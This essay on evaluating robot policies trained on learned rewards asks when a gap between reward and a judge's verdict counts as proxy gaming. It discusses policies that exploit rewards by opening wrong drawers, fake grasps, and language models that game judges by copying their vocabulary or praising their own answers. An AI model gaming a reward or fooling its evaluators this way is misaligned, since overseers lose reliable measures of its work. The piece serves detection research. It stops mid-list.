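In the paper that introduced Robometer, Liang and colleagues trained a policy on a real robot arm, using a rival reward model, RoboReward 4B, both to score attempts and to determine when each had succeeded. The model often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The attempt then ended early as a success, and training reinforced the mistake.

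The initial policy put a bowl on the table in 20% of trials. Training with RoboReward raised this to 55%, and training with Robometer raised it to 85%. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, success stayed at 20% with RoboReward and rose to 70% with Robometer. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between RoboReward and Robometer on the bowl task (11 successes against 17) could plausibly be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the difference on the corn task (4 against 14).

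Liang and colleagues were comparing a competing model with their own and didn't report how often each policy acted on the wrong object. Their explanation is plausible, but Luo and colleagues later found the same weakness in Robometer. A good success rate after training doesn't rule out this weakness, because successes and wrong-object failures rose together on the drawer task.

### Whether false accepts do more harm than false rejects

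When a judge supplies the reward, false accepts are likely to do more harm than false rejects. Suppose a robot can hold a can above a bin every time, but gets it into the bin in only 80% of attempts. If the judge accepts both outcomes, holding the can earns an average reward of 1 and trying to place it earns 0.8, so training favours holding. Now suppose the judge always rejects holding but also rejects 31% of successful placements at random. Holding then earns 0 and trying to place the can earns 0.8 × 0.69, or about 0.55. The policy gets less reward to learn from, but training still favours placing the can.

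The can task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* fits this reasoning. The rewritten instruction cut false accepts from 26.1% to 0% and raised false rejects from 0% to 31.2%. The judge's balanced accuracy on the demonstration clips fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84, but the policy learned the task much better. A lab that chose the instruction with the higher balanced accuracy would have picked the worse one for training.

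This evidence is indirect because the error rates come from clips of three demonstrations, and the judge may have made different errors on the policy's own rollouts. Fewer false accepts also can't explain every improvement, because for some other tasks the original instruction was too strict and the new one helped the judge recognize more successes.

False rejects can also ruin training if the judge rejects nearly every success in the robot's usual style, because training then discourages the behavior that succeeds. Random false rejects mostly slow learning. Luo and colleagues tried a simple rule that gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. The rule rejected 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes because the robot had nudged another drawer by more than that. After training, successes had fallen from 88 to 25 of 512. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29,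 but rollouts in which the robot opened neither drawer far enough became more common.

A cleaner experiment would start with ground-truth verdicts and add one kind of error at a time. One policy would train with a random 20% of failures marked as successes, and another with a random 20% of successes marked as failures. Two more would each train with errors concentrated in a single behaviour, such as hovering over the bin or placing the can from the left. Comparing the four policies would separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of giving the policy a pattern to exploit.

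## When a gap between reward and verdict counts as proxy gaming

On the drawer task, training on Robometer's scores raised the reward, the success rate and the number of wrong drawers opened. Whether this counts as proxy gaming depends on the definition. In the table, the figures for trained policies are the initial policy's results plus the average changes that Luo and colleagues measured over eight training runs per reward. The gap is the mean Robometer score minus the success rate.

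| Policy | Mean Robometer score | Success rate | Wrong-object failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | .32 | .17 | .14 | .15 |
| Trained on Robometer | .44 | .27 | .24 | .17 |
| Trained on ground truth | .39 | .32 | .16 | .07 |

### Whether a reward can be gamed at all

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy by one reward could make it worse by another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

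J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward pays for the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen as long as each policy always cleans the same rooms. A policy with a higher reward then cleans at least one more of the paid rooms, which makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty.

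This protection disappears if policies can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first earns more reward (1 versus 0.5) but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 1.5). Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair of rewards is hackable in this setting unless one is constant or the two rank all policies the same way.

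Robometer's score and the success rate are a hackable pair because they rank two policies in opposite orders. The policy trained on Robometer gets a higher Robometer score than the one trained on ground truth, but succeeds less often. Nearly any imperfect reward would be hackable in this sense, though, and training on Robometer did improve the initial policy on both measures. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, we can't tell from hackability whether the trained policy does well or badly.

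### Doing worse than the initial policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition with two conditions. The first is that the proxy reward R̃ was reasonable to begin with. Over the states and actions that a base policy produces, it must have a positive correlation with the true reward R:

r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ_R̃ × (R − mean of R)/σ_R ] > 0,

where σ is the standard deviation. The second is that a policy π optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward:

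J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

In one simulation, a policy controlled a few cars in traffic and earned reward for average speed. Ordinarily, faster traffic means shorter commutes. After training, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting. The true reward, based on commute time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The drawer policy shows the difference. Robometer meets the first condition because its mean score for successes (.64) is above its overall mean (.32). The policy's success rate then rose from .17 to .27, so by this definition no hacking occurred.

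That answer assumes that opening the wrong drawer is no worse than doing nothing. Suppose instead that a success is worth 1 and a wrong-object failure costs c. The initial policy is then worth .172 − .141c and the Robometer-trained policy .272 − .243c, so training made things worse if c is more than about 1. But the penalty also affects the first condition. Treating each rollout as a single step, the covariance between Robometer's score and the new true reward is

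.172 × (.64 − .32) − c × .141 × (.61 − .32) = .055 − .041c,

which turns negative when c exceeds about 1.35. Beyond that point, Robometer no longer counts as a reasonable proxy and the definition doesn't apply. The same training run is therefore hacking only for penalties in a narrow range, and more serious accidents take it out of the definition altogether.

The first condition also matters for LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. In one of Luo and colleagues' stacking runs with preset noise sequences and a blue decoy, training on LIV cut successes from 20 to 6 out of 64. Training on ground truth produced 63 successes out of 64 but lowered the mean LIV score from −.170 to −.178. Successful stacks evidently score below the initial policy's average, so LIV was probably negatively correlated with success from the start. If so, Laidlaw and colleagues would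 call LIV a bad reward rather than a hacked proxy, even though the drop in successes looks like hacking.

### A true reward that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked with language models and used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimized a policy against each proxy. As optimization continued, the gold score usually rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

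They measured the distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

with R = 0 for the initial policy and with α and β fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far. Between these two points, more training does harm but the policy is still better than it was at the start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton would call this overoptimization, while Laidlaw and colleagues would not yet call it hacking.

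Success in the drawer runs had not peaked. In the experiment with the second initial policy, the success rate had risen by 1.1 percentage points after 10 rounds, 3.1 after 20, 6.2 after 30 and 8.4 after 40. Someone watching only for a fall in success would have missed the wrong-object failures, which rose at every one of these checkpoints.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also suggest reading the gap between the proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far training has exploited the proxy. In the table at the start of this section, training on Robometer raises the gap only from .15 to .17, because two changes offset each other. An idle attempt scores about .18 and counts 0 for success, a gap of .18. Turning it into a success changes the gap to .64 − 1 = −.36, and turning it into a wrong-object failure changes it to .61. Training on Robometer did both about equally often. Training on ground truth mostly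 turned idle attempts into successes, so its gap shrank to .07. The exploitation is visible in the .10 difference between the two trained policies but barely visible in the change from before to after training on Robometer.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, recommends reporting both scores separately, along with the change in the gap since the start of training. The gap also depends on the units of the reward. Adding a constant to the true reward can make the gap arbitrarily large without changing how policies are ranked. Gaming can also occur without a fall in the true reward. Wahi describes a change to a language model's prompt that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the model's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

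A gap can even grow without any exploit. Suppose a reward is the true value plus independent random noise, both normally distributed, and a lab keeps only the rollouts with the highest rewards. On average, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

(variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of noise).

With equal variances, half the gain comes from noise, but the selected rollouts are still better than average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive this formula and note that if this were the only kind of noise, the true reward would never fall as the proxy rises.

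Before calling a gap between the reward and a judge's verdict proxy gaming, evaluators should identify a behaviour that earns reward without fulfilling the task and show that optimizing the reward made that behaviour more common.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

Comparing the policy before and after training shows what changed. On the drawer task, 14% of the initial policy's rollouts were wrong-object failures, which no learned reward can have caused. But the comparison can't show why the additional failures appeared after training, because any kind of training might make a robot better at pulling drawers, including the wrong ones.

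A second policy, trained from the same starting point on a ground-truth reward, serves as a control, and the comparison depends on the quality of that control. Because of the shared starting point, the difference between the two policies' final rates equals the difference between their changes. Training on Robometer led to 8.3 percentage points more wrong-object failures (10.2 − 1.9).

- The control policy has to learn. If its success rate had stayed at 17%, the lack of new wrong-object failures would mean little. It rose by 14.5 points.
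- Both policies should move about equally far from the start. Luo and colleagues measured a mean KL divergence of 2.46 per decision for the policies trained on Robometer and 2.33 for the controls, so the extra failures don't reflect a larger change in behaviour.
- The control reward has to be right. A policy trained on a predicate that accepts a mug lying on its side may learn to tip mugs over. Laidlaw and colleagues left out this control for their language model because the "true" reward there was another learned model, which they found a policy could also hack.

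Changing the instruction or the scene shows which cue a policy follows. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) defines a visual shortcut as a policy π(A | U, Z) in place of the intended policy π(A | U, T), where A is the action, U the visual information needed to do the task, Z an irrelevant visual cue and T the instructed task. Both policies behave alike in training if each task always comes with its own cue, so the test swaps the cues between tasks. The shortcut rate is the share of attempts with swapped cues in which the robot tries to do the task that the cue suggests.

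In the simulated test, the shortcut cue was the camera angle, and a robot counted as taking the shortcut if its gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl. SmolVLA, a small model, never took the shortcut, but versions of it with other vision-language backbones did after training on the same recordings. All these policies learned by imitating demonstrations, so they had no reward to exploit and their shortcuts can't be proxy gaming.

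*APT* (2026) explains why imitation invites this. If the scene nearly determines the instruction in the training data, the uncertainty that remains about the instruction ℓ after seeing the image v is at most some small ε. The instruction can then add at most that much information about the action a:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε.

A policy that ignores the instruction therefore does almost as well in training as one that follows it.

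Changing only the instruction is a weak test of whether a policy can find the named object in the image. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a policy, π0.5, whose arm goes to a different object when researchers replace its internal representation of the instruction with that of another task's instruction. The arm may do so because the new instruction selects a familiar movement. Moving the object as well would test whether the policy can find it. The drawer policy takes no instruction as input, so only a change of scene can test it.

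Changing the instruction is also a quick way to test a reward or a VLM judge, because the same videos can be scored again. If the new instruction names the upper drawer, the verdicts on the two kinds of drawer rollout should swap. Robometer's scores did not swap, so a judge that also fails this test would be a poor check on Robometer.

A policy can learn a shortcut even from a correct reward, because it can still learn the wrong goal (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent trained to reach a coin in a fixed place went to the wrong place when the coin moved. A control policy trained on the ground-truth reward would show the same habit, so a behaviour that appears under both the learned and ground-truth rewards points to a shortcut.

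### Patterns and their likeliest causes

| Likeliest cause | Before training | After training on the learned reward | After training on ground truth | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gaming | The behaviour is absent or less common | More common | No comparable rise | The reward scores the behaviour above the rollouts it replaces |
| Shortcut learning | The habit is often already there | Present | Often present too | The robot follows the cue when the scene separates it from the task |
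| Specification gap | People may already object to some successes | Reward and stated criterion pass, people object | Criterion passes, people object | Raters can name the missing requirement |
| Judge error | Verdicts may be right or wrong | Verdicts conflict with a sensor | Verdicts may conflict there too | Another camera view changes the verdicts |

The drawer criterion passes a rollout even if the upper drawer opens too, and this specification gap affected both rewards. Successes in which the upper drawer also opened became more common under each reward, and the difference between the two is small enough to be chance. When only successes that left the upper drawer alone are counted, the gain was 4.8 points under Robometer and 10.8 under ground truth. The revised criterion makes Robometer look worse but still shows a gain.

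### A position habit and a reward that favours it

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a badly specified goal and bad generalization can occur together; the stacking task involves both.

Before any training on Robometer, the stacking policy already used a shortcut, mostly choosing a cube by its position. With the nearly red decoy, it took the cube in the first position in 74% of its stacks in one scene, and in 78% after the two cubes swapped places. In a second scene, the figures were 17% and 23%. The preferred position differed between scenes, but swapping the cubes hardly changed how often the policy chose each position.

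Robometer's average scores for the initial policy's stacks also depended more on position than on the cube.

| Cube stacked | Taken from first position | Taken from second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | .55 | .73 |
| Nearly red decoy | .52 | .67 |

Taking a cube from the second position raises the reward by .15 to .18, while taking the right cube raises it by .03 to .06. A wrong stack therefore receives a higher reward than a correct one when the target cube is in the first position. In this arrangement, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% under the Robometer reward and disappeared under the ground-truth reward. The shortcut explains the original 20%, but the reward caused the increase, so the increase counts as proxy gaming.

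When the target cube is second, the reward and the task favour the same position. Training on Robometer eliminated wrong stacks and raised the success rate to 88%, as a sound reward might. But Luo and colleagues tested each trained policy only in the arrangement it had trained on, so the policy may have learned either to pick the red cube or just to take the second one. The same uncertainty applies to the ground-truth policies, because a policy that always takes the cube in the same position can earn full reward when the arrangement is fixed. Swapping the cubes after training would show which behaviour each policy had learned.

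Mixing the arrangements in training would normally discourage the shortcut, but with Robometer's reward it might encourage it. If each cube is second half the time, a policy that always stacks the target gets an average reward of (.55 + .73)/2 = .64, and one that always takes the second cube gets (.73 + .67)/2 = .70. The second policy scores higher although it succeeds only half the time. Under a ground-truth reward, the two policies would average 1 and 0.5. The Robometer scores come from the initial policy's rollouts, so this is a forecast, but it shows how a reward can create a shortcut as well as reinforce an existing one. A swap test would reveal the position habit, but only the ground-truth control would trace it to the reward.

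### What remains unclear without a ground-truth control

When a real robot has no sensor for the outcome, a lab may be able to compare only the initial policy and the policy trained on the learned reward. If an unwanted behaviour is more common in the trained policy, the cause could be the learned reward, a shortcut that would develop under any reward, or a general gain in skill. In the Franka arm trials, only comparison with the ground-truth policies made it clear that little of the rise in wrong-object failures would have happened without the learned reward.

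Scoring the initial policy's rollouts can show whether the reward favours the behaviour. If it does, gaming is more plausible, but the scores don't show that the reward made the behaviour grow during training. A stronger substitute is to change the suspect part of the reward and retrain from the same initial policy. If the behaviour no longer grows while the success rate still rises, the original reward was probably responsible. Luo and colleagues did this with their re-rendered reward, though it required a simulator. They also trained the ground-truth controls in simulation and then ran them on the real arm, which works if the simulator matches the real task closely enough.

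People can also supply the control reward by judging every training rollout, as in the real-robot experiments by Lee and colleagues. This is practical for a short run but not for thousands of rollouts, and the policy may learn to exploit the raters' mistakes.

The missing measurement also makes it harder to tell a reward error from a specification gap. In both cases the reward is high and people object, but in a specification gap the robot met the stated criterion. Asking raters about the criterion separately from their other objections can help, but their answers won't settle whether it was met if the camera hides the drawer.

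## How large the gap must be

There seems to be no published threshold for how far a robot's reward can rise above the judges' verdicts before the gap counts as proxy gaming. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that the threshold in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is the initial policy's true reward, not the size of a gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as a proxy reward far above the true one, but does not quantify "far".

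The closest published numbers are for language models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one known shortcut, such as praising its own answer. They defined the start of hacking as the first step where the average score with the bonus exceeded the score without it by a set amount (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and a set share (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%) of the top-scoring answers used the shortcut. In four of six runs, the 12 combinations of these thresholds put the start within 14 steps of one another, but in another run they were up to 142 steps apart.

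These thresholds depend on the size of the bonus. An average gap of 0.10 means that about a fifth of the answers earned the 0.5 bonus. With a bonus of 1, the same behaviour would have produced a gap of 0.20. The team also knew which shortcut to count because they had planted it.

A threshold on the raw gap can also miss gaming completely. From the second initial policy on the drawer task, Luo and colleagues measured these changes:

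| Training reward | Mean Robometer score | Success rate | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +.061 | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Ground truth | +.056 | +13.3 points | −1.6 points |

Training on Robometer raised its mean score by 0.061 and the success rate by 0.084, so the gap between them shrank. Over the same training, the robot opened the wrong drawer more often.

### Putting reward and verdict on one scale

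Wahi defines the gap between a proxy and a true reward only when the two have a declared common scale. A Robometer score of .61 and a success rate of 17% don't have one, and a shaped reward that totals 240 points is even harder to compare with a success rate. The initial policy's rollouts can provide a common scale, because they show how often judges passed rollouts with a given reward before training.

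Let m(r) be the share of the initial policy's rollouts with a reward near r that the judge passed. After training, each new rollout i has a reward r_i, and the old relation predicts that it will pass with probability m(r_i). The gap is then

D = (mean of m(r_i) over the new rollouts) − (share of the new rollouts that the judge passes).

If a given reward indicates the same thing after training as it did before, D should be close to zero. The counts below are invented. They describe a robot that gets a shaped reward for keeping its gripper near the handle and for moving the drawer.

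| Total reward | Initial rollouts | Passed | m(r) | New rollouts | Expected to pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 120 | 6 | 5% | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 10–20 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 60 | 18 | 17 |
| 20–30 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 100 | 80 | 45 |
| All | 200 | 45 | | 200 | 100 | 64 |

The old relation predicts 100 passes, but the judge passed 64, so D is 18 percentage points. Nearly all of the gap comes from the top row, where the pass rate fell from 80% to 45%. A researcher would watch those rollouts first and might find the gripper hovering at the handle.

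This works for shaped rewards because it doesn't depend on the reward's scale. Multiplying every reward by ten would change only the labels in the first column. The method also allows for random noise in the reward, because m(r) already counts the initial policy's failed rollouts that scored high by chance. However, rollouts need the same time limit before and after training, since a robot that hovers for twice as long can collect twice the reward.

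The 95% interval for D here is about 10 points either way, and about half of the variance comes from the 30 initial rollouts in the top row. The top row often has few initial rollouts, because a weak initial policy rarely earns a high reward. A trained policy may also earn more than any initial rollout did, which leaves nothing to compare it with. The lab could then use the pass rate in the top row as the minimum it should expect from a sound reward.

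A more serious limitation is that the scale includes the reward's original mistakes in its baseline. If training only makes high-reward rollouts more common, without changing the mix of successes and failures at each reward level, D will be zero, however many failures the reward favours. The formula for training with a KL penalty describes this case, because the weight it gives a rollout depends only on that rollout's reward.

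The drawer task comes close to this, because reweighting the initial rollouts by their Robometer scores predicted the rise in successes to within 0.3 points. If the trained policies' scores were spread like the reweighted ones, D would have been about −0.3 points, even though wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 points. Applying the same method to a "wrong drawer" verdict would have explained all but 3.0 of those 10.2 points. The common scale therefore detects new exploits well, but detecting a failure that the reward overrated from the start requires comparison with a ground-truth control.

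### What a judge's ordinary errors do to the gap

A judge with fixed error rates can produce a large raw gap even without gaming. In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) built a model that generates video of robot rollouts and used GPT-5 to judge whether the robot succeeded. They tested the judge on 100 real RoboArena recordings with human labels, 50 of them successes. It passed 66% of the successes (its recall) and rejected 90% of the failures (its specificity), so it agreed with the human labels on 78 recordings.

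Let p be a policy's true success rate, s the judge's recall and c its specificity. The share of rollouts that the judge passes is then

q = s p + (1 − c)(1 − p).

A perfect reward that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure has a mean of p. With the GPT-5 judge, it would differ from the pass rate as follows:

| True success rate = mean reward | Judge's pass rate | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | −1 point |
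| 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| 80% | 55% | 25 points |

If training raises true success from 20% to 80%, the gap grows by 26 points even though the reward is perfect. Subtracting the initial gap doesn't help, because the judge misses a third of successes and training has made successes four times as common. The common scale removes this false alarm. On the initial rollouts, m(r) would be 66% for a reward of 1 and 10% for a reward of 0, so it would correctly predict the judge's 55% success rate after training.

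The correction applied earlier to the invented drawer judge recovers the true success rate. Written with recall and specificity, it is

p = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the equation for q. For the GPT-5 judge's pass rate of 54.8%, the estimator gives (0.548 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.66 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.448/0.56 = 80%.

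### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The correction treats s and c as known, but they come from 50 recordings each. If n is the number of new rollouts, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled successes and failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/n₀] / (s + c − 1)².

With 100 new rollouts, the three terms in the first bracket are 0.00248, 0.00287 and 0.00007. Dividing their sum by 0.56² gives 0.0173, and the square root gives a standard error of 0.13. The 95% interval therefore extends about 26 percentage points either way, from 54% to 106%, even though values above 100% are impossible.

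Just over half of this variance comes from the labelled recordings, and almost all of that share comes from the 50 successes. If the judge scored an unlimited number of new rollouts, the interval would still extend 19 points either way. A person who labelled the same 100 new rollouts would get within 8 points without any correction, so a lab that can get those labels shouldn't rely on this judge.

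*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the split of successes and failures among the labels that makes the interval shortest. Here that would be about 86 successes and 14 failures, which would narrow the interval from 26 points to 23. But 14 failures are far too few to show whether the judge accepts a particular exploit, so a lab looking for gaming should probably not use this split.

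*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested recommendation systems and estimated its judge's specificity on a movie catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A judge can also look unbiased while making errors in both directions. In the same paper, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these partly cancelled, so the net bias was only 4 percentage points.

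The smaller the denominator s + c − 1, known as Youden's J, the more the correction magnifies errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when J is small. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the best of Navasardyan and colleagues' thirteen judges had a J of about 0.54 on average but only 0.20 on assembly. At a J of 0.20, a 3-point error in the pass rate becomes a 15-point error in the corrected success rate.

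The variance formula also assumes that the rollouts are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles cases that are not independent with a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate thousands of times from resampled data. Its cases were pairs of comments on scientific papers, so each round resampled whole papers and also drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A robot lab could resample whole training runs or scenes in the same way.

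### When the correction hides gaming

The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, so new failures that the judge readily accepts can defeat it.

Suppose true success stays at 20%, but 40% of the trained policy's rollouts are now fake grasps. The reward counts these as successes, so the mean reward is 60%. If the GPT-5 judge passes fake grasps as often as real ones, it passes 0.66 × 60% + 0.10 × 40% = 43.6% of rollouts, which the formula corrects to 60%. The corrected pass rate then equals the mean reward, even though two thirds of the rollouts counted as successes are fake.

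*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which concerns language models trained on automatic checks, has a simple way to express this. The accepted share of outputs is

p_accepted = p_G + p_H,

where G stands for correct outputs and H for hacked ones. If training moves probability from G to H, the accepted share stays the same. A second judge that accepts the same set can't reveal the change, no matter how many outputs it scores.

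Some failures of the correction are visible because they produce impossible values. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of language-model judges, 30 of 35 corrected values exceeded 1, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 1. Random error can't easily explain such results, which suggests that the error rates used in the correction don't apply. If the GPT-5 judge passed 75% of a new policy's rollouts, the corrected rate would be 116%, and the lab should suspect that the judge had started accepting something new. The correction can also fail without this warning and give a rate between 0 and 100%, as the fake grasps show.

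The correction also can't detect failures that a judge never reports. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula can only return zero or a negative number. A judge that never reports a wrong-object failure would cause the same problem on the drawer task.

Before blaming the reward for a gap, a lab can calculate how far the judge's error rates would have to move to explain it. Suppose the reward counts 95% of rollouts as successes and the judge's corrected verdicts give 80%. If the judge's recall fell from 66% to 57% after training, correcting for the lower recall would give 95% too. An arm that blocks the camera slightly more often could easily cause that fall. A 15-point gap is therefore weak evidence against the reward until someone has labelled enough of the new policy's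 successes to rule it out.

### How small a difference an experiment can detect

Even with perfect verdicts, a difference between two policies has to exceed chance variation. If both succeed, or commit some failure, at a rate near p in n independent rollouts each, the 95% interval for the difference extends about

h = 1.96 √(2p(1 − p)/n)

on either side. At a rate of 30%, h is 28 points with 20 rollouts per policy, 12 points with 120 and 6 points with 512. A true difference equal to h would be missed about half the time. Detecting a 10-point difference in four experiments out of five takes about 330 rollouts per policy.

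The experiments by Luo and colleagues show what real designs have achieved.

| Design | Rollouts per reward | Extra wrong-object failures under Robometer | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five training runs per reward | 512 from each run | 9.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Franka arm, three training runs per reward | 40 from each run | 14.2 points | about 10 points |

Each reward has 2,560 rollouts, 512 from each of five training runs. Applying the simple formula to the pooled rollouts would greatly overstate the precision, giving an interval of ±2.2 points, because policies trained on the same reward can turn out differently and all the policies shared the same 512 seeds. Luo and colleagues accounted for both by resampling training runs as well as seeds, so their published interval is wider.

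More rollouts from one trained policy can't substitute for more training runs. With three runs on each reward, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups. Even if all three runs on the learned reward did worse than all three controls, an exact permutation test would give a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs on each reward, the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or 0.03. This test therefore needs at least four runs on each reward to reach conventional significance, and with four it does so only if every run on one reward does worse than every run on the other.

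### Combining many machine verdicts with a few human ones

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses labels to learn how the judge behaves and then assumes that it behaves the same way elsewhere. Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by taking the human labels from the new rollouts themselves. A judge gives a verdict V on every rollout, people give a verdict H on a random sample, and the estimated success rate is

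(mean of V over all rollouts) + (mean of H − V over the labelled rollouts).

The second term, called the rectifier, measures the judge's net error on this policy. Suppose the GPT-5 judge passes 1,096 of 2,000 rollouts (54.8%). In a random sample of 100 of these rollouts, people pass 80 and the judge passes 55, so the rectifier is 0.25 and the estimate is 79.8%. If training had taught the robot a fake grasp that the judge accepts, people would reject it, and the rectifier would lower the estimate in proportion to how common the fake grasp is.

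Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to robots with a simulator in place of the judge. They tested a policy on real objects, repeated each test in a simulated copy of the scene, and then ran hundreds more in simulation only. For a policy that puts objects on a plate, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% interval for the mean score was 0.160 wide, versus 0.187 from the real tests alone. By their measure of savings, matching that precision without the simulator would have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot.

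For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the savings were a little over 20%. When the team dropped the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator stopped being useful. They explain that the method helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do.

The GPT-5 judge would fail this condition at a true success rate of 80%. It disagrees with people on about 29% of rollouts, so H − V has a variance of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for H alone. With 100 human labels and 2,000 machine verdicts, the estimate above would be accurate to within about 9 or 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the human labels alone.

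A version called PPI++, described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, fixes this by giving the machine verdicts a weight λ:

(mean of H over the labelled rollouts) + λ × (mean of V over all rollouts − mean of V over the labelled rollouts).

A λ of 1 gives the original method and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.36, which narrows the interval to 7 points either way, as if the lab had 125 labels instead of 100. The gain is small because the judge is weak. At a success rate of 50%, a judge that was right on 95% of successes and 95% of failures would make 100 labels as useful as about 500.

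Choosing λ from a small sample can make the interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that also adjusts its weight to the data, and found that its intervals could miss the true mean more often as they added simulations. The intervals from their own method are valid for any sample size, but wider.

The reward can also serve as the judge. If people label the initial policy's rollouts, m(r) is the chance that a person passes a rollout with reward r, and a lab can use m(r_i) in place of V. The rectifier is then the mean of H − m(r_i), which is the negative of the common-scale gap D. A lab that measures the gap with human verdicts can therefore get a corrected success rate from the same labels.

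### Which rollouts people should label

Lyu and colleagues had people review only the rollouts where PROVE and the simulator's predicates disagreed. One of the two had to be wrong in each of these rollouts, so this was an efficient way to find out which was right more often when they differed. An audit like this can't find an exploit that both the reward and the judge count as a success.

Suppose the reward and the judge agree on 1,600 of 2,000 rollouts, and 80 of those 1,600 are fake grasps that both count as successes. Suppose also that the lab can collect at most 200 human labels.

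| Audit | Labels where they agree | Labels where they disagree | Fake grasps it should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Random | 160 | 40 | 8 |
| Half from each group | 100 | 100 | 5 |

Splitting the labels between the two groups is often the best choice, provided the lab weights the results. In the last row, each labeled agreement represents 16 rollouts and each labeled disagreement represents 4. If people overturn the judge on 5 of the 100 agreements and 40 of the 100 disagreements, the lab estimates 5 × 16 + 40 × 4 = 240 judge errors, or 12% of all rollouts. Without weights, it would report 45 in 200, or 22.5%. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points, slightly better than the 4.5 points of a random audit, and the split gives the lab more disputed rollouts to learn from.

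The PROVE audit did not measure how often the shared verdicts were wrong, but labelling a random 500 of the 17,323 would have been enough. If one in ten was wrong, that sample would have given the error rate to within 3 percentage points.

A third group should contain the rollouts with the highest rewards, because strong training pushes a policy towards them. Wang and colleagues counted shortcuts only among answers that scored at least 0.99, and didn't calculate the share of shortcuts when there were fewer than 20 such answers. Badithela and colleagues chose their real tests at random and left for future work methods that concentrate on the least reliable cases. Robot labs can already use fixed groups like these, as long as every rollout has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

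Hiding the machines' verdicts from raters matters here too. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed raters the judge's verdict, and by the paper's own account this biased their labels towards that verdict.

### A decision rule

No single size of gap can separate gaming from its alternatives, but a lab can set a threshold for its own experiment.

1. Before training, the lab lists the behaviours it will count, such as opening the wrong drawer, and chooses the smallest increase that would matter, δ.
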